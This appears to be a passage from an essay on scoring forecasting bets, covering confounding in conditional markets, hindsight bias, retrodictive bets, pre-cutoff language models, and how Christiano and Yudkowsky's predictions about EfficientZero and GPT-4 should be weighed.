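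Readers of the transcript disputed whether the speed was unprecedented. One pointed out that an influenza vaccine took about five months in 1957, compared with about eleven months for Covid. Another replied that flu vaccines adapt an existing product every year, and that the fastest on a list of other important vaccines, rabies, took four years. Shulman's description holds up if flu is excluded.

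Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same events. He said that if he had reasoned in what he took to be Shulman's style, he would have predicted in early 2020 that somebody would build mRNA vaccine factories outside the United States long before American approval, and that countries like Israel would pay high prices for early doses. Shulman answered that in this scenario regulation improved even more than it actually did. He called the actual improvement "a dramatic shift", though abysmal compared with what would have been reasonable.

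Both descriptions can be true, because the two men were using different standards. One reader estimated that the fastest countries took about ten months and could have taken three with immediate approval. Ten months was quick by historical standards, but the pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of people a month, so a seven-month delay did enormous harm. Shulman's historical standard is the useful one when people have ten months to respond to a danger, but beating the record hardly matters if they have only three.

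Together, the bets fit a world in which governments are bad at changing people's behaviour but industry responds well to urgent demand. Shulman used a similar picture when he argued that AI would spread through the economy despite a good deal of stupidity. But he had not predicted this combination, since he had thought control at least about as likely as not.

### Can a bet show whether a safety measure works?

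Someone deciding on a safety measure wants to know how much it would reduce the risk, and conditional bets seem a natural way to estimate this. Ann and Ben could bet on whether there will be a disaster, with the bet counting only if the government adopts the measure. They could make a second bet that counts only if it does not. With many traders, each bet has a market price, and the difference between the prices seems to show how much the measure changes the risk. Robin Hanson has long proposed choosing policies this way, and his two sets of refuge tickets work on the same principle.

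The main flaw is that governments don't adopt safety measures at random. Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous, with a 40 percent risk of disaster, and half are safe, with a 5 percent risk. The measure halves the risk in either kind of world. Officials can tell which kind they are in, and they adopt the measure only in a dangerous one.

| | Risk with the measure | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
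| Dangerous world | 20% | 40% |
| Safe world | 2.5% | 5% |
| Prices of the conditional bets | 20% | 5% |
| Prices if a coin decides | 11.25% | 22.5% |

Traders who can't see which world they are in will price disaster at 20 percent with the measure and 5 percent without it. Both prices are correct, because disaster is four times as likely in worlds that have the measure, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home. But an official who took the prices as advice would abandon a measure that works, and the overall risk would rise from 12.5 to 22.5 percent.

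Statisticians call this confounding. The decision to adopt the measure is evidence that the world is in a bad state, even though adopting it is a good idea. Hanson's tickets have the same problem. If refuge tickets cost more when a government starts engineering the climate, traders may think that the programme is dangerous, or that governments will try it only when the climate is already in a terrible state.

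The cleanest remedy is for officials to toss a coin, adopting the measure on heads and rejecting it on tails. The decision then gives no evidence about which world they are in, and the prices become 11.25 and 22.5 percent. Officials could promise to do this in only 1 percent of cases, chosen by lottery, and let the bets count only in those. Each conditional bet would then count only once in 200 cases, so the stakes would have to be 200 times larger to give traders the same reason to think hard. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market can reliably reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen, and they also made payments larger for unlikely options.

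For catastrophic risks, even a 1 percent chance of deciding by coin flip is hard to accept. In a dangerous world, it means a 0.5 percent chance of going without a measure that would have cut the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, getting honest advice this way would lead to eight million deaths on average. Traders might also doubt that any government would obey the coin, in which case they would go back to guessing which world they are in.

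Another remedy is to give traders the officials' information before the final prices count, or let the officials trade. In a dangerous world, the price of disaster with the measure would still be 20 percent, and a well-informed trader would put the risk without it at 40 percent. But officials in this example always adopt the measure in dangerous worlds, so all bets there on disaster without the measure are cancelled, and a trader could put that risk at 4 percent or 90 percent without losing money.

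Traders could instead make the bets also depend on a public warning sign, such as a serious accident, to compare worlds that look equally dangerous. This helps only if the sign reflects what officials know. If the sign sometimes appears in safe worlds too, officials who can tell the difference will still adopt the measure only in the dangerous ones, and the prices of bets that depend on the sign will again be 20 and 5 percent.

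None of these remedies makes traders better informed. A coin toss ensures that the two prices are estimates of the right quantities, but those estimates are still opinions if nobody has tried the measure before.

### What if the warning works?

People who warn of a disaster hope to be wrong. Suppose Ann says there is a 40 percent chance of disaster if nobody acts. The government is alarmed and adopts a safety measure, and no disaster follows. Ben says this shows she was exaggerating.

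Ann's 40 percent chance of disaster applied to a world in which nobody acted. Somebody did, so a bet on that forecast is off, and neither she nor Ben gains any bits from it. Their forecasts for what would happen with the measure in place can still be scored. If Ann gave disaster a 20 percent chance with the measure and Ben gave it 2.5 percent, Ben gains 0.29 bit over Ann because no disaster occurred. Ann can't avoid that loss by pointing out that the measure helped, since her 20 percent already allowed for it.

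Ann may lose more on her view of people. If she thought the government was careless and had only a 20 percent chance of acting, while Ben said 60 percent, its decision to act gives him 1.6 bits. When someone predicts both that a danger is deadly and that nobody will do anything about it, a successful response is strong evidence against their view of institutions but leaves their view of the danger almost untested.

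Ann might object that the government acted only because she warned it. In that case, her forecast should have allowed for her own influence. Publishing a forecast can change what the government does, so she may reasonably give action a higher chance if she publishes than if she keeps the forecast secret. If she expects to be persuasive, she can say so beforehand and earn bits if the government acts.

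The public is unlikely to separate how dangerous a threat was from how well precautions worked. When Bryan Caplan announced that he had won all his bets about Ebola, a reader of Econlib (2018) worried that people would say the disease had never been a threat and stop funding research on drugs and vaccines. Caplan's wins were evidence about how many people would die given the precautions that countries took, but they could not show how many would have died without those precautions.

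A forecaster can just as easily commit the opposite abuse, predicting doom every year and crediting every escape to some precaution. To prevent this, Ann has to say in advance what would count as acting and how much risk would remain if people acted. She can also look for places that ignored her warning. Before the year 2000, the United States and Britain spent heavily to stop computers from failing when the date changed. Italy and Russia did much less but also had few serious failures, which is evidence that the danger was smaller than many people had feared. But countries that relied less on computers also had less reason to prepare, so the comparison has some of the same confounding as the conditional bets.

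## How can a bet about the past be made fair?

A retrodictive bet is a bet on what a worldview would have predicted about something that has already happened. Such bets can be settled quickly. Anyone can look up in an afternoon how Italy and Russia fared in January 2000, while a bet on the next scare like Y2K might take decades to settle. There are also thousands of past cases to bet on, and bettors don't have to survive a catastrophe to collect. The difficulty is that usually nobody made a prediction from the worldview at the time, so somebody has to work out now what it would have been, often already knowing what happened.

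In November 2021, after weeks of failing to find good bets on the future, Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past. He said past cases were concrete and often had details that neither man knew yet but both could check. Christiano was willing, though he thought the main advantage was speed. He was "more scared" of letting Yudkowsky choose arbitrary things to predict, because the result would depend heavily on who knew the subject. He also pointed out that they disagreed mainly about whether people spend money effectively on things that would make a lot of money, so the best historical cases would come from outside AI. About an hour later, Yudkowsky said arguing about the past was "noticeably more interesting, confusing, and perhaps productive" than arguing about the future.

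Yudkowsky had already suggested in September that the two men would find it easier to bet if they saw only the values for 2010 and 2011, not a graph over time. Both would extend the same line if they saw the whole curve, but with only two points they would have to rely on their worldviews, one expecting frequent jumps and the other expecting few. Yudkowsky recognized that this works only if neither person already knows the field.

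### Did human evolution look like a jump?

Yudkowsky asked whether the rise of human intelligence didn't look, on the surface, much more like his view than Christiano's, since one species had won the whole race with "zero competitors". Christiano agreed that the winner had taken nearly everything, as in Yudkowsky's view, though he would have said that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind. But he did not expect AI to develop the same way, because companies can copy each other's successes, which species cannot do, and investors can put huge sums behind similar projects, so large coalitions beat small ones.

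Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary investor in cheetahs who can copy other species. This investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, who stay slow until very late, when they are intelligent enough to build fast vehicles. So even a market of sensible investors might overlook the line of development that matters.

Christiano thought this compared the wrong things. Humans outrunning cheetahs corresponds to AI working as a better robot, but he cared about when AI would start helping people design better robots and better AI, which he expected to begin years before the end. Evolution has no counterpart to this, because early humans did not help natural selection breed faster animals. Yudkowsky replied that once AI could replace human designers, the world would be about to end or would have ended already.

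They agreed on nearly all the facts and disagreed about which part of the story corresponds to AI, so there was nothing to score. Cotra added that if evolution made its key innovation well before humans appeared, the matching step in AI might be the invention of neural networks decades ago rather than something still to come. Yudkowsky admitted that he rejects the comparison with evolution when it favors the other side, as when people argue that AI will turn out kind because humans turned out fairly kind.

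Evolution contains narrower questions that two people could bet on. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman cites Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of brain cells. Brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents, but only 1.1 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is about 13 times as heavy. Shulman took this as some evidence that primates had better hardware rather than a new algorithm. Someone who had never seen the figures could have given a probability for them before looking. A bet against Shulman would have been unfair because he had already seen them.

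### The vaccine forecast of early 2020

Yudkowsky's other attempt was his imitation of Shulman, in which he predicted early vaccine factories abroad, sales to countries like Israel, and Donald Trump overriding any regulator who stood in the way. Most of this did not happen, so Yudkowsky concluded that this style of reasoning leads to many errors without hindsight, though he acknowledged that he might not know how to use it.

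That concession greatly weakens the test, because Yudkowsky was writing his opponent's forecast and already knew which parts would be wrong. Shulman's case for fast growth had rested on sectors that regulators mostly leave alone, such as software, warehouses and factories, and not on pharmaceuticals. A reader who also knew what had happened then wrote a different forecast on Shulman's behalf, and it fits the events well. In that forecast, health care is overregulated but an emergency brings unusual effort, so vaccines arrive sooner by an amount that is hard to predict.

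So a critic and a sympathiser, both working after the fact, derived different forecasts from the same worldview, and only the sympathiser's was right. Shulman's actual bet that the vaccines would come unusually fast is better evidence than either forecast, because he made it before anyone knew the outcome.

Whether the imagined forecast even failed depends on who is judging. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020, before large trials, and Israel reportedly paid well above the usual price for early doses. A generous judge might give the forecast half marks, while a strict one would object that the Russian vaccine did not use mRNA and that Israel began vaccinating only after American regulators had authorised the vaccine it bought.

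### How much does knowing the answer distort a probability?

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this in experiments published in 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, and for most of them that sentence was false.

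Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened thought it more likely than students who had not been told. Their estimates were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, or roughly double the odds.

The probabilities of a question's four possible outcomes average 25 percent. If Ann knows the answers and her probability for what happened rises from 25 to 35.8 percent as a result, she gains about half a bit per question without any insight. Over twenty questions, that adds up to about 10 bits, or odds of more than a thousand to one. If Ben also knows the answers, her advantage cancels out only to the extent that hindsight affects them both equally.

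Asking people to ignore what they know did little good. Fischhoff told another 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their probabilities were still 9.2 points too high on average. Students asked to guess how uninformed people had answered gave probabilities that were 8.7 points too high. In a related study, people made predictions just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

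These numbers may not be reliable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but two later ones failed. Some evidence also suggests that people can correct for the bias. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first gave it a probability of 59 percent on average. When asked to judge it as they would have before the event, they lowered this to 49 percent, about enough to offset the usual bias. But a bet is hard to trust if it depends on both sides correcting themselves equally well, so questions whose answers neither side knows are safer.

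Hindsight also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won thought this was highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered. Someone who knows the outcome is therefore likely to reveal it by accident when writing a summary for two bettors.

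### Who knows the field, and who picks the cases?

Christiano's worry about unequal knowledge applies even when nobody has hindsight in Fischhoff's sense. Suppose Ann gives 50 percent to a claim about birds' brains because her worldview implies nothing about it, and Ben gives 95 percent because he once read a book on the subject. If the claim is true, Ben outscores Ann by 0.93 bit, entirely because of his reading.

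The choice of cases can bias the score more. Suppose twenty historical cases bear on the dispute, and ten favour each side by half a bit each, so the total is zero. If Ann writes an essay about only five of the ten that favour her, a reader who scores them correctly will give her 2.5 bits, or odds of 5.7 to 1. Ben could write an equally convincing essay about five of the cases that favour him.

Each likelihood ratio in Ann's essay is right, but the reader has scored the wrong event. The reader has learned only that Ann could find five favourable cases among twenty. If every case was equally likely to go either way, she could do that more than 99 percent of the time, so it is almost no evidence for her view.

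Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could tell, the software industry of 1980 to 2000 refuted Christiano's view, because small teams kept beating big corporations. A reader made a similar point about startups in general. Another replied that successful startups are the wrong sample. If all startups together, including the failures, return 10 percent a year while the rest of the economy returns 5 percent, investors are getting an ordinary reward for risk. A return of 100 percent a year would seriously challenge Christiano's view.

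People can also wait until after the event to choose what to measure. Yudkowsky recalled that around 2000 everybody was impressed by the rising clock speeds of computer chips. When clock speeds stopped rising, people could redraw the graph with some other quantity and report that Moore's law had continued. Christiano expected the same quarrel over AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo. He would say that it fit the trend if you extended the trend backwards, and Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend before.

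### Can evidence count if everyone already knew it?

Yudkowsky based his view of intelligence partly on the fact that humans evolved, so giving him points for that fact afterwards seems like cheating. But it would also be odd if the only known case of general intelligence counted for nothing.

The philosopher Clark Glymour described the underlying puzzle, now called the problem of old evidence, in 1980. An onlooker who is already certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1 whichever theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fact cannot change her confidence in either theory. Yet scientists do count old facts as evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds per century, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

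One answer is a retrodictive bet, which uses the probability each theory would give the fact if nobody knew it yet. This works well enough for Mercury, because physicists can easily imagine not having measured one orbit. It is much harder to say what anyone would believe about intelligence if they did not know that humans had it. The philosopher Daniel Garber argued instead that the new thing Einstein learned in 1915 was that his theory implied the old result. By that standard, Yudkowsky could earn credit for showing that his view has an implication about human evolution that nobody had noticed, but not for retelling the familiar story.

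The onlooker also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If she gives the two views even odds after years of reading about human origins, those odds already include the evidence from evolution, so she shouldn't add another 2 bits for it.

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating it, which means fitting a fact its author already knew. William Whewell thought successful predictions were special, and John Stuart Mill thought they merely impressed the ignorant. Patrick Maher gave an example in 1988 in which one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth. Another sees the first 99 results, writes them down as a theory, and adds a guess about the hundredth. Both theories fit the same 99 tosses, but almost anybody would bet with the first person, who apparently has some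 method that works.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober later traced the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any record, including its accidents, and will then predict badly. Prediction guards against this because the author cannot adjust a theory to results that have not come in. Fitting a theory to known results is much less suspicious when there was little to adjust, and Einstein's equations had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to match Mercury's orbit.

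Both worldviews in the 2021 debate can easily be adjusted to fit the past. Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields, but a reader noted that the boundaries of a field are easy to move. Very few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers flew, so his view allows for a jump there. If the field is flight in general, including balloons and airships, it was fairly crowded, and the jump is harder for his view to explain. Yudkowsky has similar freedom in deciding which animals count as competitors and when the key innovation took place. Unless they fix such choices in advance, a good fit with history is only weak evidence for either view.

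### A procedure for betting on the past

Most of these problems have practical remedies, which Ann and Ben could combine as follows.

1. They agree on a type of question and a rule for drawing cases, such as every tenth entry in a published list, before either of them has looked at the list.
2. A third person who does not know the outcomes gives both of them the same packet of information, taken only from sources that existed at the chosen date.
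3. Each tells the third person privately which cases they recognise. If either knows how a case came out, both skip it.
4. Each writes down a probability without seeing the other's, and a sentence on how it follows from their worldview.
5. They take every answer from a source that they named at the start.
6. They score all the remaining cases in bits and publish the total, whoever it favours.

The rule for drawing cases should allow only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. Otherwise a question can give away its own answer, a problem Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and the question is reused in a 2025 test because its answer is known. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so anyone who sees the question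 in the test can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8 percent of one published set of questions and at least 10 percent of another.

Questions written after the event are worse, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. One set built from news articles included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Simple programs with little forecasting ability correctly answered over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in that set by picking up such patterns.

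Removing a technology's name from the packet, as well as hiding its graph, would stop Ben from remembering how it developed. But predicting with Christiano's worldview requires knowing how many people worked on the technology and how much money was at stake. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano about machine translation, he said he would first want to know both. So, as a compromise, the packet should leave out the name but give staff numbers and spending for 2010 and 2011, along with the two values from the graph.

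The two sides of a bet about the past have to agree early on which source will settle it. In a dispute about economic history, Christiano said he had chosen his test for a fast takeoff, a one-year doubling of output with no four-year doubling first, to exceed any plausible precedent. A reader then found a dataset with two precedents for the same pattern on a slower timescale, around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted that his statement had probably been wrong, but he doubted the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the pattern less sharp. He may well be right, because the dataset combines many estimates of ancient populations and assumes that output per person hardly changed. But if the two sides had bet on it, they would now be arguing about the archaeological evidence. Christiano ran a similar risk when he predicted that experts on animals would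 rate human brains far above others at controlling a body, provided the experts held no "identifiably crazy views" on related questions. Someone would have to choose those experts before hearing their opinions.

Suppose Ann and Ben follow the procedure for 40 technologies. Ann gives each a 20 percent chance of jumping far above its trend in the following year, and Ben gives each 5 percent. Ann gains 2 bits on Ben for each technology that jumps and loses about a quarter of a bit for each that doesn't. If four technologies jump, Ben finishes 0.9 bit ahead, and if five do, Ann finishes 1.3 bits ahead. A single case can decide the winner, so it matters that neither of them chose the list.

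The main drawback is that the procedure excludes the cases people most want to argue about, such as Covid and the Second World War, because everybody knows how they turned out. Only obscure events remain, and a worldview might predict the price of industrial chemicals well and still be wrong about catastrophe.

### Forecasting the Civil War from 1863

Ege Erdil treats famous cases differently in the essay *Retrospective forecasting*. He asks what chance the Confederacy had of winning the American Civil War on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg. The forecaster may use today's understanding of how the world works, but only those facts about the state of the world that people could have known in June 1863. For instance, an economist could apply what economists have since learned about wartime inflation, but only to prices from before the battle.

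Erdil justifies this with Bayes' rule. To learn from history, a person has to imagine being back before the events happened and judge how probable each theory made them. The collapse of the Soviet Union counts in favour of free-market economists only if their theory made it likely on the information available beforehand.

He distinguishes this from asking what people thought at the time, which requires using their theories as well as their facts. The second question is the right one for judging Lincoln, who may have been a skilful leader in a war he was bound to win or a reckless one who got lucky. Written records sometimes show what people thought. For example, economists have estimated the Confederacy's chances from the price of its bonds in Amsterdam, counting it as victorious if it could repay its debts. Those prices are free of hindsight, which can't be guaranteed for any modern reconstruction.

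Letting forecasters use modern understanding is risky when the aim is to score worldviews. Erdil acknowledges that a forecaster can build the outcome into the theory, and regards this as ordinary overfitting. It would be hard to avoid with the vaccines, because much of what anyone now believes about regulators in a pandemic comes from watching them in 2020. Someone who applies that belief to the facts of January 2020 will forecast very well, but their score won't be evidence for their worldview. A forecaster could reduce the problem by using only theories based on other cases.

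One commenter on the essay suggested testing the method itself by comparing two theories on past events, then checking whether the winner also does better on future events.

### Models that have never read the answer

A language model could make fair forecasts about the past if its makers trained it only on text written before the events in question. But most models are trained on so much text that it probably includes the outcomes. Researchers who test them on past questions often tell them to ignore whatever happened after a certain date, which is the same instruction Fischhoff gave his students.

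In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to. They gave nine models about 200 questions whose answers were probably in their training data and about 275 whose answers came too late to be there, and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally badly on both sets. It closed only 48 percent of the gap in their Brier scores. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, where the events are more famous.

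The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both, which makes leaked answers the more likely explanation.

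Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the leak. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later events in 98.8 percent of their explanations, yet they benefited more from hidden knowledge than the other models did. This is a problem for methods that look for leaks in what a model writes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes one such method, which splits an explanation into separate claims and works out when each could first have been known. It can catch a claim that relies on later information, but it may miss a probability that is more accurate than the stated reasons justify.

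Letting a model search the internet adds further leaks, even with a date filter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The pages may have been old, but the pandemic had influenced how the search engine ranked them. Anyone using an ordinary search engine to prepare a packet for Ann and Ben would have the same problem.

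The more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models, one for each year, each made by training the previous year's model further on the new year's text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models that can answer questions in conversation. The training data for the 2019 model in such a series contains nothing about Covid, so a researcher could give the model the facts of January 2020 and ask when a vaccine would arrive.

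Other projects go back much further. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1913. Even the examples used to train it to follow instructions contained only vocabulary from historical documents. They built a test of 2,344 events to measure the model's knowledge of its own period and detect any later information. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and mentions a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

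These models are tiny by current standards because there is not much old text to train on. A bad forecast may mean that the event was surprising or only that the model is weak, so He and colleagues treat their models' accuracy as a lower bound on what was predictable. The models also don't represent Christiano's or Yudkowsky's worldview. A researcher could describe each worldview to a model and ask for a forecast based on it, but anyone writing those descriptions would already know the last hundred years of history.

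The questions come from such people too. Somebody could ask the 1946 version of Ranke-4B how likely a government was to let a few officers launch its missiles after its leaders had died. But hardly anyone would think to ask this if the Soviet Union had not built Perimeter.

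## How should points from many bets be added up?

In November 2021 Yudkowsky conceded a Bayes point to Christiano over a program that learns to play Atari video games. Both men thought the point was small, but it was harder to know how to weigh it against points that might come later. Anyone who keeps score over a long series of bets faces the same problem.

### EfficientZero

The program was EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). After the equivalent of two hours' play on each game, it averaged 190 percent of human performance. DQN, an older program from DeepMind, needed about 500 times as much play to do comparably well.

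Yudkowsky posted the EfficientZero result on 3 November and said that, if true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. EfficientZero, an improved version of DeepMind's MuZero, had learned from about 100,000 frames of play, compared with MuZero's 200 million. That 2,000-fold difference could overstate the gain in efficiency, because MuZero had also reached higher scores. It would be more useful to compare how much play each system needed to reach EfficientZero's scores.

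The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated the gain in efficiency from a graph. After the same amount of play, the most efficient version of MuZero reached about 50 percent of human performance and EfficientZero about 190 percent. If scores rise in proportion to play, MuZero would need 3.8 times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano suspected the true figure was somewhat higher but found a fourfold gain plausible. He guessed that the field had improved twofold the year before and fourfold the year before that, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain in two years was normal for software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view.

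Three weeks later Christiano listed three things that had turned out to be boring. The gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky first thought. DeepMind had published similar results within days, so outsiders had not left it behind. DeepMind had also apparently never cared much about learning Atari games from so little play. Christiano said that if only one of the three had been boring, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. But Yudkowsky could gain from that outcome only if he had given it a higher probability than Christiano did, and therefore a lower probability to two or three boring results. So Christiano had to "collect some epistemic credit every time something looks boring".

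Bayes' rule gives the score here too. Suppose Christiano had given an 80 percent chance to at least two boring results and Yudkowsky had given 60 percent. Christiano would gain 0.42 bits if at least two results were boring and lose one bit otherwise. The actual point has no such value, because neither man gave a probability and Christiano wrote his list after the event.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed, and blamed part of his mistake on rushing to share exciting news without allowing for how often such news turns out to be less impressive than it first seemed. He added that progress that comes in sudden jumps still looks slow almost all the time, so nobody can judge it from one case. If progress does come in jumps, he said, Christiano would win "soft steady Bayes points" in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

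### Small gains against rare losses

Both arguments are correct, and an example shows how they are compatible. Ben concentrates his probability on the trend continuing, giving a 5 percent chance that AI progress will jump in any one period. Ann spreads her probability more widely and gives a jump a 15 percent chance.

In a quiet period Ben gains log2(0.95 ÷ 0.85), or 0.16 bit. In a period with a jump, Ann gains log2(0.15 ÷ 0.05), or 1.58 bits. After nine quiet periods Ben is 1.44 bits ahead, and a single jump then leaves him 0.14 bit behind. One jump cancels Ben's gains from just under ten quiet periods, so they tie in the long run if jumps come in about 9 percent of periods.

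| Jumps in 20 periods | Chance if Ben is right | Chance if Ann is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% | Ben leads by 3.2 bits |
| 1 | 38% | 14% | Ben leads by 1.5 bits |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | Ann leads by 0.3 bit |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | Ann leads by 2.0 bits |
| 4 | 1% | 18% | Ann leads by 3.8 bits |

Even after 20 periods, Ben has an 18 percent chance of leading if Ann is right, and Ann has a 26 percent chance of leading if Ben is right. Counting only the periods each of them won is a much worse guide to who is right, because Ben wins 17 of the 20 periods if events go exactly as Ann expects.

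The share of periods with jumps at which Ann and Ben tie depends slightly on the scoring rule. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) give a formula for it in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. By that formula, they tie at 9.2 percent under the log score and 10 percent under the Brier score. If jumps came in 9.5 percent of periods, Ann would win under one rule and Ben under the other.

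Yudkowsky's weeks and years fit the same pattern. Suppose Ann gives a jump a 1.5 percent chance in any week and Ben gives it 0.5 percent. Ben gains about 0.015 bit on Ann in a quiet week, too little to notice. Ann gains 1.58 bits on Ben when a jump happens, so if one comes every two years, she finishes just ahead.

How many points Ben loses on a jump depends on the probability he gave it. He would lose 3.9 bits if he had given it 1 percent, but only 0.58 bits if he had given it 10 percent. Christiano made this point about EfficientZero. He thought jumps of that kind had a chance of roughly 10 percent or more, and said Yudkowsky could not win much by citing isolated examples. To win, Yudkowsky had to give such jumps more than 10 percent and accept losses on all the unsurprising results in between.

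Yudkowsky had no storyline for the near future, but he was willing to bet weakly against a large set of Christiano's predictions. One critic complained that this left Christiano to take all the risks while Yudkowsky judged him against an unstated standard. The complaint is fair unless Yudkowsky also writes down numbers, which he could do without a storyline. For example, if Ben makes 20 independent predictions at 90 percent each, Ann can simply assign 80 percent to all of them. Relative to Ben, she loses 0.17 bit whenever a prediction comes true and gains 1 bit whenever one fails. With two failures Ben wins by about 1 bit, and with three Ann wins by about 0.1 bit.

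### Did GPT-4 break the trend?

Yudkowsky had already applied this argument to language models in September 2021. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he compared betting on trends to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. He accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for the views of Christiano and Dario Amodei, because it had performed much as they expected and they had been more specific than he had. But he said their theory would lose "significantly more Bayes points than it previously gained" if GPT-4 did not improve impressively.

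He also said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 followed the benchmark trends but did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman answered that people's impressions of earlier models had matched the benchmarks well, and that he expected this to continue.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the trend held. According to the company's technical report, its engineers had accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. When people compared GPT-4's answers with those of GPT-3.5, its immediate predecessor, they preferred GPT-4's about 70 percent of the time. The training cost was also unsurprising. Yudkowsky had calculated that on Christiano's view somebody ought to spend $120 million on training GPT-4, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had cost more than $100 million.

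GPT-4 was plainly better than GPT-3, the model Yudkowsky had named. OpenAI said that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation, which sounds a little like his guess, but GPT-3.5 was itself a large improvement on GPT-3.

Christiano and Shulman deserve a little credit for expecting no breakdown between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Yudkowsky had said a breakdown was more likely somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so he mostly expected the same thing. If he had given a breakdown by GPT-4 a 15 percent chance and they had given it 5 percent, they would have gained 0.16 bits on him when none happened. Treating GPT-4 as a refutation of Yudkowsky overstates this small gain, because a breakdown could still come later and would lose them far more points.

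### When one cause settles many questions

Luck matters less over a larger set of bets, but the results often share a cause. When they do, adding up the scores counts the same evidence several times.

Suppose Ann and Ben bet on ten AI benchmarks in the same year, with Ann giving each a 15 percent chance of a jump and Ben 5 percent. Somebody discovers a better way to train models, and all ten benchmarks jump. If Ann and Ben both knew beforehand that only such a discovery could cause a jump, and that it would lift every benchmark at once, then the ten bets amount to one, and Ann leads by 1.58 bits. Adding up the ten scores would instead give her 15.8 bits, or odds of 59,000 to 1 in her favour. For the same reason, Ben would have earned 0.16 bits rather than 1.6 if no benchmark had jumped.

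Most questions are neither independent nor identical. If, after one jump, Ann raises her probability for the next benchmark to 70 percent and Ben raises his to 60, a second jump gives Ann 0.22 bit. Revising forecasts this way works only if the answers arrive one at a time. If they arrive together, Ann and Ben have to say in advance how each result would change their other forecasts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so hardly anyone will do this in full. A cruder remedy is to group the questions by their likely causes and score one question from each group, chosen beforehand.

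Christiano's three boring results about EfficientZero should be scored together because they are related. If DeepMind had quietly built something similar, the published gain was probably modest, and if DeepMind never cared about the task, a small team's success at it was less remarkable. Christiano sensibly treated the three results as one test and claimed one point.

Long bets also overlap in time. If Ann and Ben make a three-day weather forecast every day, they make Tuesday's before they know how Monday's turned out. Henzi and Ziegel handle this by splitting the forecasts into three series, one for days 1, 4, 7 and so on, one starting on day 2 and one starting on day 3. Within each series, every forecast resolves by the time the next one begins, so the evidence can be multiplied as usual. They then average the three products, because multiplying them would treat forecasts that overlap in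 time as separate evidence.

### Stopping while ahead

A long contest also gives each side many chances to declare victory. Ben's friends can publish the score after nine quiet periods, and Ann's friends can wait to publish it until after the next jump.

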